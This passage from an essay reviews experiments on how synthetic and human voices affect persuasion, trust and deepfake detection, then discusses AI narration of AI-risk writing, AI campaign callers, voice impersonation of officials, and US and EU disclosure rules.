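
Companies have tested AI voices on a much larger scale. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomized experiments covering 123,946 sales calls by chatbots and found no single best voice. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one. How old the voice sounded made no difference overall, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone.

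An average experiment in this series had about 25,000 calls. If these were split equally between two voices, the experiment could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.04 standard deviations, so the result for age rules out all but a tiny average effect. The best voice also depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or weekend. Some of these patterns may be real, but testing so many combinations will produce a few differences by chance.

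Plain statements were also more effective at selling than questions, including rhetorical ones. This recalls the experiments on falling and rising pitch, but Jia and colleagues changed the words, so their result is evidence about phrasing, not intonation.

Tone could easily matter more to a customer deciding whether to stay on the line than to somebody estimating the chance of an AI takeover, because the customer decides in seconds and is judging the caller as much as the product. The sales calls are therefore better evidence that the ideal voice varies with the audience than evidence of which voice would suit a warning about AI.

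### Adding a voice to a chatbot

The experiments described so far compared one voice with another, whereas *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) compared text alone with text plus a voice. In that study, 2,165 American adults asked what looked like a chatbot 20 set questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same scripted answers as text, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

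People who heard the voice found the chatbot more humanlike and rated its answers as more accurate. The voice did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they planned to check the answers elsewhere. With about 1,080 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.12 standard deviations in perceived trustworthiness, so any effect of the voice on it was probably small.

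This study is from the time of Google's Bard, an early chatbot, when few people had heard a chatbot speak, so a voice may have impressed participants more than it would now. The study also measured only ratings. Someone can rate an answer "mostly accurate" instead of "somewhat accurate" without believing anything new, particularly when the question was not their own.

*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) measured the attitudes of 212 people, but only towards a camera brand. A software agent recommended a camera by text, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice that adapted its intonation to stress what the customer didn't already know, as people do without thinking. People who heard the adapted voice liked the brand more than people who read the text. They also found the agent more humanlike and felt that it was speaking to them personally, and these impressions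 statistically accounted for the difference.

The same technique might help with a difficult argument about AI. In "the system aims at the *score*, not at what the developers wanted", the stress shows the listener which distinction matters. The voice could help people follow the reasoning instead of just making them like the speaker. The camera experiment can't separate these effects, because a camera recommendation isn't hard to follow.

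Synthetic voices may also be less persuasive than human ones. *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) tested how 228 people responded to spoken messages debunking myths about COVID-19 vaccines. The human voice seemed more credible to listeners and influenced their attitudes more, especially when the message told a story. But credibility ratings did not explain the human voice's extra advantage with stories, another sign that rating a speaker highly is different from agreeing with the speaker.

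If the groups were equal, about 114 people heard each kind of voice and only 57 heard each combination of voice and message. By the sample-size rule, the study could reliably detect a difference of 0.37 standard deviations between voices, but it could reliably detect that stories increased the human advantage only if the increase was at least 0.75 standard deviations. Both results are therefore likely to be exaggerated. Synthetic speech has also improved since then, and listeners who now mistake a synthetic voice for a person's may respond to it as they would to a person's.

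The most recent spoken experiment is also the smallest. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people argued with OpenAI's GPT-5 about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid". Twenty-four of them held the conversation aloud while a transcript appeared on the screen. They moved further towards the AI's position than people who had discussed an unrelated subject, so a speaking AI can change minds. But only 32 people had the equivalent typed conversation, so the comparison was too small to show whether speech was more or less persuasive than typing.

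In the typed conversations, appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion. Moore and colleagues found the same in 750 debates from an earlier study. This correlation is weak evidence that the appeals backfire, because an AI may turn to authority when its other arguments are failing, though it is consistent with the poor result for expert opinion in Grace and Young's survey.

### AI-made podcasts

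In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made podcasts with Google's NotebookLM, which can turn a set of articles into a conversation between two synthetic hosts. The podcasts covered six disputed subjects, including gun control and whether obesity is a disease. The researchers also built pages of search results on each subject, with a short AI summary. The podcast and the search page took the same stance, which was for, against or balanced. All 483 participants used both, and half began with the podcast.

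Wang and colleagues report that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more, but their own analysis doesn't support this. The difference they found, about 0.10 standard deviations, was in attitudes across the whole study, including answers people gave before they had heard or read anything. The order could not have affected those earlier answers, and the difference in how much attitudes changed afterwards was not significant.

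The raw figures show how similar the two groups were.

| Change in attitude | Podcast first | Search page first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 41% |
| Stronger | 24% | 26% |
| Weaker | 17% | 18% |
| Switched sides | 18% | 15% |

One result hints that podcasts matter. Among people who started with a podcast, hearing one that argued for a proposition raised agreement by 0.64 points more on a seven-point scale than hearing a balanced one. Among people who started with a search page, a page that argued for the proposition had no detectable advantage over a balanced page. But this result was one of eight such comparisons and was only just significant. An earlier study that compared podcasts directly with search results found no significant difference.

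The experiment also shows how hard it is to compare media fairly when people use them as they normally would. The search page offered ten sources, and readers could click on any of them, whereas the podcast combined the material into one account. Participants found podcasts engaging but complained that they couldn't check the sources. A difference in attitudes could come from the hosts' voices, the selection of material or the reader's freedom to choose what to read.

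### What the small experiments could have missed

The table applies the sample-size rule to the main comparison in each voice experiment. The calculations use one answer per person and equal groups, unless the table lists two group sizes. Experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand could be somewhat more precise.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect it could reliably detect | Outcome |
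|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female AI voice on the phone | 2,150 | 0.09 | Political views |
| Chatbot with or without a voice | 1,080 | 0.12 | Rating of trustworthiness |
| Male or female speaker on climate | 320 | 0.22 | Beliefs |
| Podcast or search page first | 240 | 0.26 | Attitudes |
| Human or AI voice on vaccines | 114 | 0.37 | Attitudes |
| Adapted voice or text for a camera | 70 | 0.48 | Attitude to a brand |
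| Spoken or typed argument with an AI | 24 and 32 | 0.76 | Agreement |

Only the phone experiment was nearly sensitive enough to detect an effect as small as the 0.08 to 0.11 advantage of video over text that Wittenberg and colleagues found, and it compared two voices, not a voice with text. The three studies that tested whether a speaking AI changes more minds than a typing one, or than a human speaker, are at the bottom of the table. Two of them found an advantage, one for a voice over text and one for a human voice over a synthetic one, but both true effects could be several times smaller than they appeared.

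### Can listeners tell?

People are sometimes good at spotting a fake voice. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) gave 501 participants real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They told participants that half the speeches were fake and gave them the right answer after each one. Participants judged 57% of the speeches correctly from a transcript, 81% from audio and about 86% from video with sound. The participants evidently relied more on how the presidents spoke than on what they said.

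Hearing the speaker therefore helped people judge at least whether the speech was real. But actors had voiced those fakes, and in a second experiment, participants recognised 83% of fake videos with an actor's voice and only 72% of those with a synthetic one. The researchers made the synthetic versions with the best software of 2023, and newer voices are probably harder to detect.

Biden and Trump are also two of the most familiar speakers in the world. People do much worse with unfamiliar voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short clips of scam phone calls, half in synthetic voices and half read by people. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were often fairly confident in their wrong answers.

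A result below 50% suggests that listeners relied on cues that misled them. They said they listened for pauses, "um"s, rhythm and emotion. But Bhatti and colleagues had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, and a person reading a scripted "um" aloud can easily sound false. The study used only two human readers and two synthetic voices, so different readers could have produced quite a different score. It is better evidence that these cues are unreliable than that people are fooled at any particular rate.

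Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial. The listeners marked less than half of the fully synthetic recordings. This may understate how well they detected synthetic speech, because the scoring divided each recording into fifths of a second. A listener who correctly suspected a whole recording but flagged it only once would have been scored as missing almost all of it.

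Listeners nevertheless rated the real and synthetic recordings differently on qualities such as how mechanical they sounded, so they seem to have noticed a difference without drawing the right conclusion from it. Neither a label vouching for a recording's origin nor a warning about malicious use clearly affected their accuracy overall, but with about 23 people in each condition, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

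People who can't tell that a voice is synthetic may take its confident tone as a sign that the speaker knows something, when the tone is only a software setting.

A fake recording of a known expert would misrepresent who is speaking as well as how confident they are. Most people know Christiano's voice far less well than a president's, so a synthetic recording of him calling AI takeover nearly certain, or dismissing it, would probably fool more listeners than the fake speeches by Biden and Trump did.

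## AI voices in public messaging and policy

Software now reads much of the new writing on AI risk aloud, usually within a day or two of publication. People also use synthetic voices to present podcasts, talk to voters by phone and imitate officials, and each of these uses can mislead listeners in a different way.

| Use | Where the words come from | What a listener may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
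| Narration | A named author | The tone shows how sure the author is |
| Invented presenter | A model's retelling of a document | The hosts have read the document and judged it |
| Interactive caller | A model working for a campaign or company | The caller believes what it argues |
| Impersonation | Whoever made the fake | The imitated person said it |

### Narrating a named author

Each episode of the Nonlinear Library, a podcast feed, opens with a notice that text-to-speech software is reading, followed by the title, author and date. Its material comes from the rationalist and effective altruism communities, where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. One episode is Katja Grace's account of the AI Impacts survey, in which short written arguments barely changed people's estimates of the risk.

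The communities' own websites later adopted AI narration. The Effective Altruism Forum introduced it for every new post in June 2023. Two months later, in *Announcement*, peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) extended it to popular older posts and said that human narration of the forum's selected posts would stop. LessWrong also offers AI narration through a player on its pages and podcast feeds.

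LessWrong was still releasing audio daily in late November 2026, according to a listing on moon.fm. One week's episodes included a plan to slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies use for research, and an attack on Anthropic by Nate Soares, who spoke in person to an audience at Harvard. The narration company, TYPE III AUDIO, also lists work for Redwood Research, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in a testimonial for the company that the narrations have increased its reach.

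These listeners miss some of the content as well as the author's voice. The narration of one November post left out six footnotes, another left out three, and the podcast apps don't show the charts and tables. Writers often put their qualifications in footnotes, so a narration can make an argument seem more certain than the written version does, even when the voice is flat.

The publisher also has to choose a voice. LessWrong once asked its audience to vote on three voices that the narration company considered about equally clear and accurate. A vote like that shows which voice people enjoy, which may not be the one that best helps them notice a weak step in an argument.

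Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI has a more elaborate audio edition, with separate synthetic voices for the people he quotes. One episode runs 2 hours and 17 minutes for 128,000 characters of text, according to *A Note from Your DWATV Audio Producer*. That is roughly 155 words a minute, close to the speed at which Canadian students best distinguished strong arguments from weak ones.

Separate voices make it easier to follow who is speaking, but they also give the producer some influence over how each person comes across. When a listener complained that the main voice sounded depressed, the producer replied that its weariness suited passages about people making ridiculous claims. A listener could easily take that weariness for Mowshowitz's own attitude toward the people he was quoting.

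### Presenters who don't exist

On the Road to AGI's *AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is a 33-minute podcast episode about the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries. Its description includes the line "Made with NotebookLM", so the hosts are synthetic. At an ordinary speaking speed, 33 minutes is about 5,000 words, while the report has nearly 300 pages. What the episode leaves out probably affects listeners' beliefs more than how the hosts sound.

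Google's *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM* describes NotebookLM's podcasts as designed to reflect the sources objectively, not the hosts' opinions. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, compared a range of these podcasts with their source documents and recorded what the podcasts lost and what the model added. She calls the hosts' friendly manner "synthetic intimacy" and finds the format very generic, although each podcast is made for a single user.

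When one model writes both hosts' parts, their agreement can sound like two witnesses agreeing, but by Goldman's reasoning about repeated testimony, it adds no evidence beyond the document itself. If one host says "that's really worrying" about a passage on AI takeover, that doesn't show that anyone who read the passage was worried.

### Campaign adverts and callers

American campaigns used AI heavily in the 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated adverts, with $137 million spent on them by 11 October (Raw Story, *‘Want some crack?’*, 2026). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. These examples are mostly invented pictures, and an advert can count as AI-generated without a synthetic voice.

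Spending measures how hard campaigns pushed the adverts, not whether the adverts changed minds. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a campaign using a synthetic voice to argue for or against AI regulation. The main public uses of synthetic voices for AI risk claims are still narrations and podcasts.

Reuters reported in December 2023 that Shamaine Daniels, a candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, was using an interactive AI caller named Ashley in her campaign. Ashley told voters that it was an AI, and its voice was deliberately robotic so that nobody would mistake it for a person.

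### A governor on the answering machine

A large trial in Texas tested an authoritative voice on real voters. Governor Rick Perry recorded a call asking Republicans to support Don Willett, a judge he had appointed, in the primary for the Texas Supreme Court. Willett's campaign sent it to likely voters who probably supported Perry. According to J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, the call went out the day before the March 2006 primary and stressed Willett's conservative credentials, his record and Perry's long-standing support.

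*Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, a registry entry by Gerber, Green and Shaw (2016), describes two experiments run at once. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 1,597 precincts, which are small voting districts. The campaign called selected households in 815 precincts, with 147,660 voters, and none in the other 782, with 144,942. Because ballots are secret, the researchers had to compare whole precincts to see whether the candidate, Willett, gained votes on his opponent.

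In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned households within other precincts to receive the call or not, and used public records to see who had voted. There were 105,270 voters in households assigned to receive the call and 65,657 in the other households.

The call reached 85% of its targets, 54% through an answering machine and 31% when someone answered. Turnout and Willett's margin both seemed to rise slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

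The sample was large enough to make the turnout result informative. Even if turnout varied as much as possible, the second experiment could reliably detect a rise of about 0.7 percentage points. The smallest detectable rise is slightly larger after accounting for the tendency of people in the same household to behave alike. The vote margin is a better measure of persuasion, but it is less precise because precincts differ for many reasons.

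Kling and Stratmann (2022), in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, found that automated calls in the 2014 midterms added three votes for every thousand people called. Three extra calls raised this to seven votes per thousand, but with six calls the effect was no longer significant. These results are compatible with the Texas experiment, which was unlikely to detect an effect as small as 0.3 percentage points. J-PAL estimates that a call costs about five cents, so at one call per person, each extra vote would cost about $17. A campaign might think that worthwhile even though the call changed almost nobody's behaviour.

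Perry's call should have been a favourable case for an authoritative voice. The listeners mostly liked him, and a credible source tends to matter most when people lack firm opinions, as most do about candidates for a state court. But the trial compared a call with no call, so it can't separate the effect of Perry's voice from that of his words or his name. Many voters may also have already known whom he supported. Unlike podcast audiences, people who find a message on their answering machine haven't chosen to listen. They would probably be just as indifferent to an unsolicited recorded warning from Hinton.

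More recent field evidence also suggests caution about laboratory results. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment that Thad Kousser and colleagues ran during the 2024 election. Similar messages had greatly increased trust in elections in surveys, but a real campaign aimed at conservative Texans did not raise their turnout or general confidence, or reduce their belief that non-citizens often vote. The estimated percentage-point effects of AI risk messages come almost entirely from people whom researchers asked to read or listen, so a public campaign would probably achieve less.

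### What people think of AI outreach

A campaign also has to consider how people feel about being contacted by a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to discuss the issue. The researchers randomly varied whether the discussion would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

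The table shows how far each feature changed the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Answer | AI, not human: US | AI, not human: UK | Persuade, not inform: US | Persuade, not inform: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
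| Would avoid future contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the two AI figures in the first row and the American persuasion figure beside them. Using an AI hurt the organisation's reputation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, which is large compared with most effects of voice on opinion. Yet people were about as willing to talk to the AI as to a person, so disapproving of a caller evidently doesn't always mean refusing to speak to it.

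Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that people would find persuasion especially objectionable when an AI did it. They found no sign of this in the United States. In Britain, objections to AI and to persuasion partly overlapped, so an AI trying to persuade was less unpopular than the two separate effects would suggest.

People who saw AI as riskier reacted more strongly against a campaign that used it. In both countries, each extra point of perceived AI risk on a seven-point scale added 0.20 points to the effect of AI use on people's wish to avoid the campaign. An AI safety group that used an AI caller could therefore alienate the people most likely to support it. A company arguing that AI is safe might face less backlash, at least from people who already agree.

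The participants read a description and heard no voice, and every campaign opposed their view, so a pleasant caller who agreed with them might get a better response. The experiment does suggest why sponsors may prefer not to mention that they use AI. If disclosure reduces goodwill toward them, few will volunteer it, and a listener can't assume that an unlabeled caller is human.

### Officials and legislators

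Officials may respond differently from the public. They have advisers, they can ask for written evidence, and their decisions affect other people. They also work under time pressure and hear a lot of information in meetings and briefings.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs when they received them. Inviting mayors to a session about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay taxes on time raised the share of municipalities using such letters by about 10 percentage points.

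Officials can misjudge evidence too. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If the same bias applied to AI, officials would react too little to evidence of danger, whoever delivered it.

The closest experiment on AI measured whether legislators engaged with a message, not whether it convinced them. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories and expert information both made legislators more likely to engage with the material, for example by clicking a link, and were about equally effective.

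No known study has tested synthetic voices on officials, or compared officials' responses to hearing and reading the same argument about AI. Such a study would be hard to run. Even if all 535 members of the US Congress took part, a comparison of two voices could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 standard deviations or larger. A study of the roughly 7,400 state legislators would be only slightly more sensitive if a tenth of them took part.

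There is better evidence that people use fake voices to reach officials. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department thought the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

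Even a failed impersonation shows that a familiar voice is now much weaker evidence of who is speaking. Suppose a minister thinks a message is equally likely to be real or fake, and that a real one would certainly sound like Rubio. If only 1% of impostors could imitate his voice well, hearing it should make the minister 99% sure that the message is real. If software lets 80% of them do it, hearing it should make the minister only about 56% sure.

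An impostor can also use an institution's name to seem credible. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users text messages containing true or false news, either attributed to BBC News or without a source. The BBC's name made messages more credible, and people responded to false messages attributed to the BBC much as they did to true ones. A fake voice message from a known AI researcher, reporting that a model had escaped from a laboratory, might gain credibility in the same way.

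### The rules in America and Europe

In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them generally need prior consent to ring a mobile phone, as they already did for recordings like Perry's, and must say who is responsible for the call. Political calls to landlines are partly exempt from the consent rule.

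The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden calls, $6 million. In August 2024 it proposed that callers also be required to disclose their use of AI. The Supreme Court weakened the ruling's authority in June 2025, when it decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge could now reach a different view of AI voices, although the Act's term "artificial" describes them well. The FCC's policy may also have changed, since AI political robocalls were again a topic in *Data centers are on the ballot* (2026), a radio episode from 30 October.

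The ruling covers only phone calls, so it doesn't apply to podcasts, narrated articles or television adverts. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the United States has no federal regulation of AI in politics, though some states have their own laws.

The European Union's rules are broader. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists the AI Act among several laws relevant to manipulation with AI, along with the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains three duties that matter for voices:

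- Companies that provide AI systems which talk to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Companies that provide software for generating speech must mark its output in a form that other software can detect.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, such as a convincing copy of a real person's voice, must disclose that it is artificial.

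The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept the August date but gave providers of speech generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the detectable marks. The amendment's long delays apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, not to these duties.

Article 50 clearly covers an interactive caller and a copy of Christiano's voice. It is less clear how the article applies to generic narrators, which most AI narration of writing about AI risk uses. The software's output needs a machine-readable mark, but a voice that resembles nobody in particular is probably not a deepfake, so the publisher may have no duty to tell listeners anything.

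### Do the remedies fit the problem?

An AI label can correct a mistake about who or what is speaking, but the experiments with AI labels showed that it does much less to stop a good argument or a confident tone from persuading people. It might even make them less careful. In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played 60 people the same AI-made educational podcast and told half of them that people had made it. Those who knew it was AI-made felt less need to check its facts.

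The study had only about 30 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.73 standard deviations or larger, and its result may be exaggerated. The participants were well educated and comfortable with AI, so the result may not hold for other audiences. It is still a reason to test what listeners do after hearing a label before assuming that the label makes them wary.

The wording and position of a label probably matter. "Software is reading this article, and the publisher chose the voice" warns listeners about tone. It is also more accurate than "AI-generated", which could suggest that an AI wrote the argument and doesn't warn them about tone. People often listen to podcasts while driving or doing housework, so a spoken notice like the Nonlinear Library's will reach more of them than a line in the episode description. Putting the notice at the start should also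 help, since distrust seems to fade more easily when people learn the reason for it after hearing the message.

Requiring consent for voice copies protects the people whose voices are copied and lets them act against a company that sells a copy without permission. Listeners can infer something from that consent only if the person approves each text, as a human narrator does when agreeing to record one. Impostors ignore consent rules, so a minister who receives an urgent voice message is better protected by calling back on a number he already has.

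Transcripts let a listener go back over a difficult step, check a quotation and see the footnotes. But rereading explained only part of readers' advantage in the riddle experiments, and a transcript helps only people who open it. Narrated articles already have a written original. AI-made podcasts need more than a transcript, because listeners must be able to check the hosts' conversation against the source document. Links from each claim to the relevant page would help listeners judge the claims better than a transcript would.

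Neutral narration should reduce the persuasive effect of loudness and emphasis, but every voice has some influence. In experiments by Geipel and colleagues, listeners rated new technologies safer than readers did, even when the speakers were neutral. A voice that is too flat could also make an argument harder to follow. A publisher who wants to inform people should use clear speech at a moderate pace, stress words where the meaning requires it, and avoid adding alarm or reassurance.

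### Making sound arguments easier to hear

Good synthetic voices help people who can't easily read. When LessWrong introduced automatic narration, one writer was delighted that a dyslexic friend could finally listen to the posts. Blind people and those with little time to sit and read benefit too. Many of them would never encounter a long argument about AI if they couldn't listen to it.

As an invented example, suppose an article has 1,000 readers, whose belief in its claim is 6 points higher when the argument is strong than when it is weak. For listeners, the gap is only 4 points. The publisher adds an audio version, 300 readers switch to it, and 500 people listen who would not have read the article. The gap falls by 2 points for the 300 and rises from zero to 4 points for the 500. The audio does more good than harm here, even though each listener judges the argument less well than a reader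 would.

An audio version could do more harm than good if most listeners would otherwise have read the article, or if the voice made weak arguments as convincing as strong ones. Publishers can influence both by keeping the text beside the player, reading out footnotes that qualify a claim, and describing any chart the argument depends on. They can also choose a voice by testing whether listeners can explain the argument and find its weakest step, rather than by asking which voice they like best.
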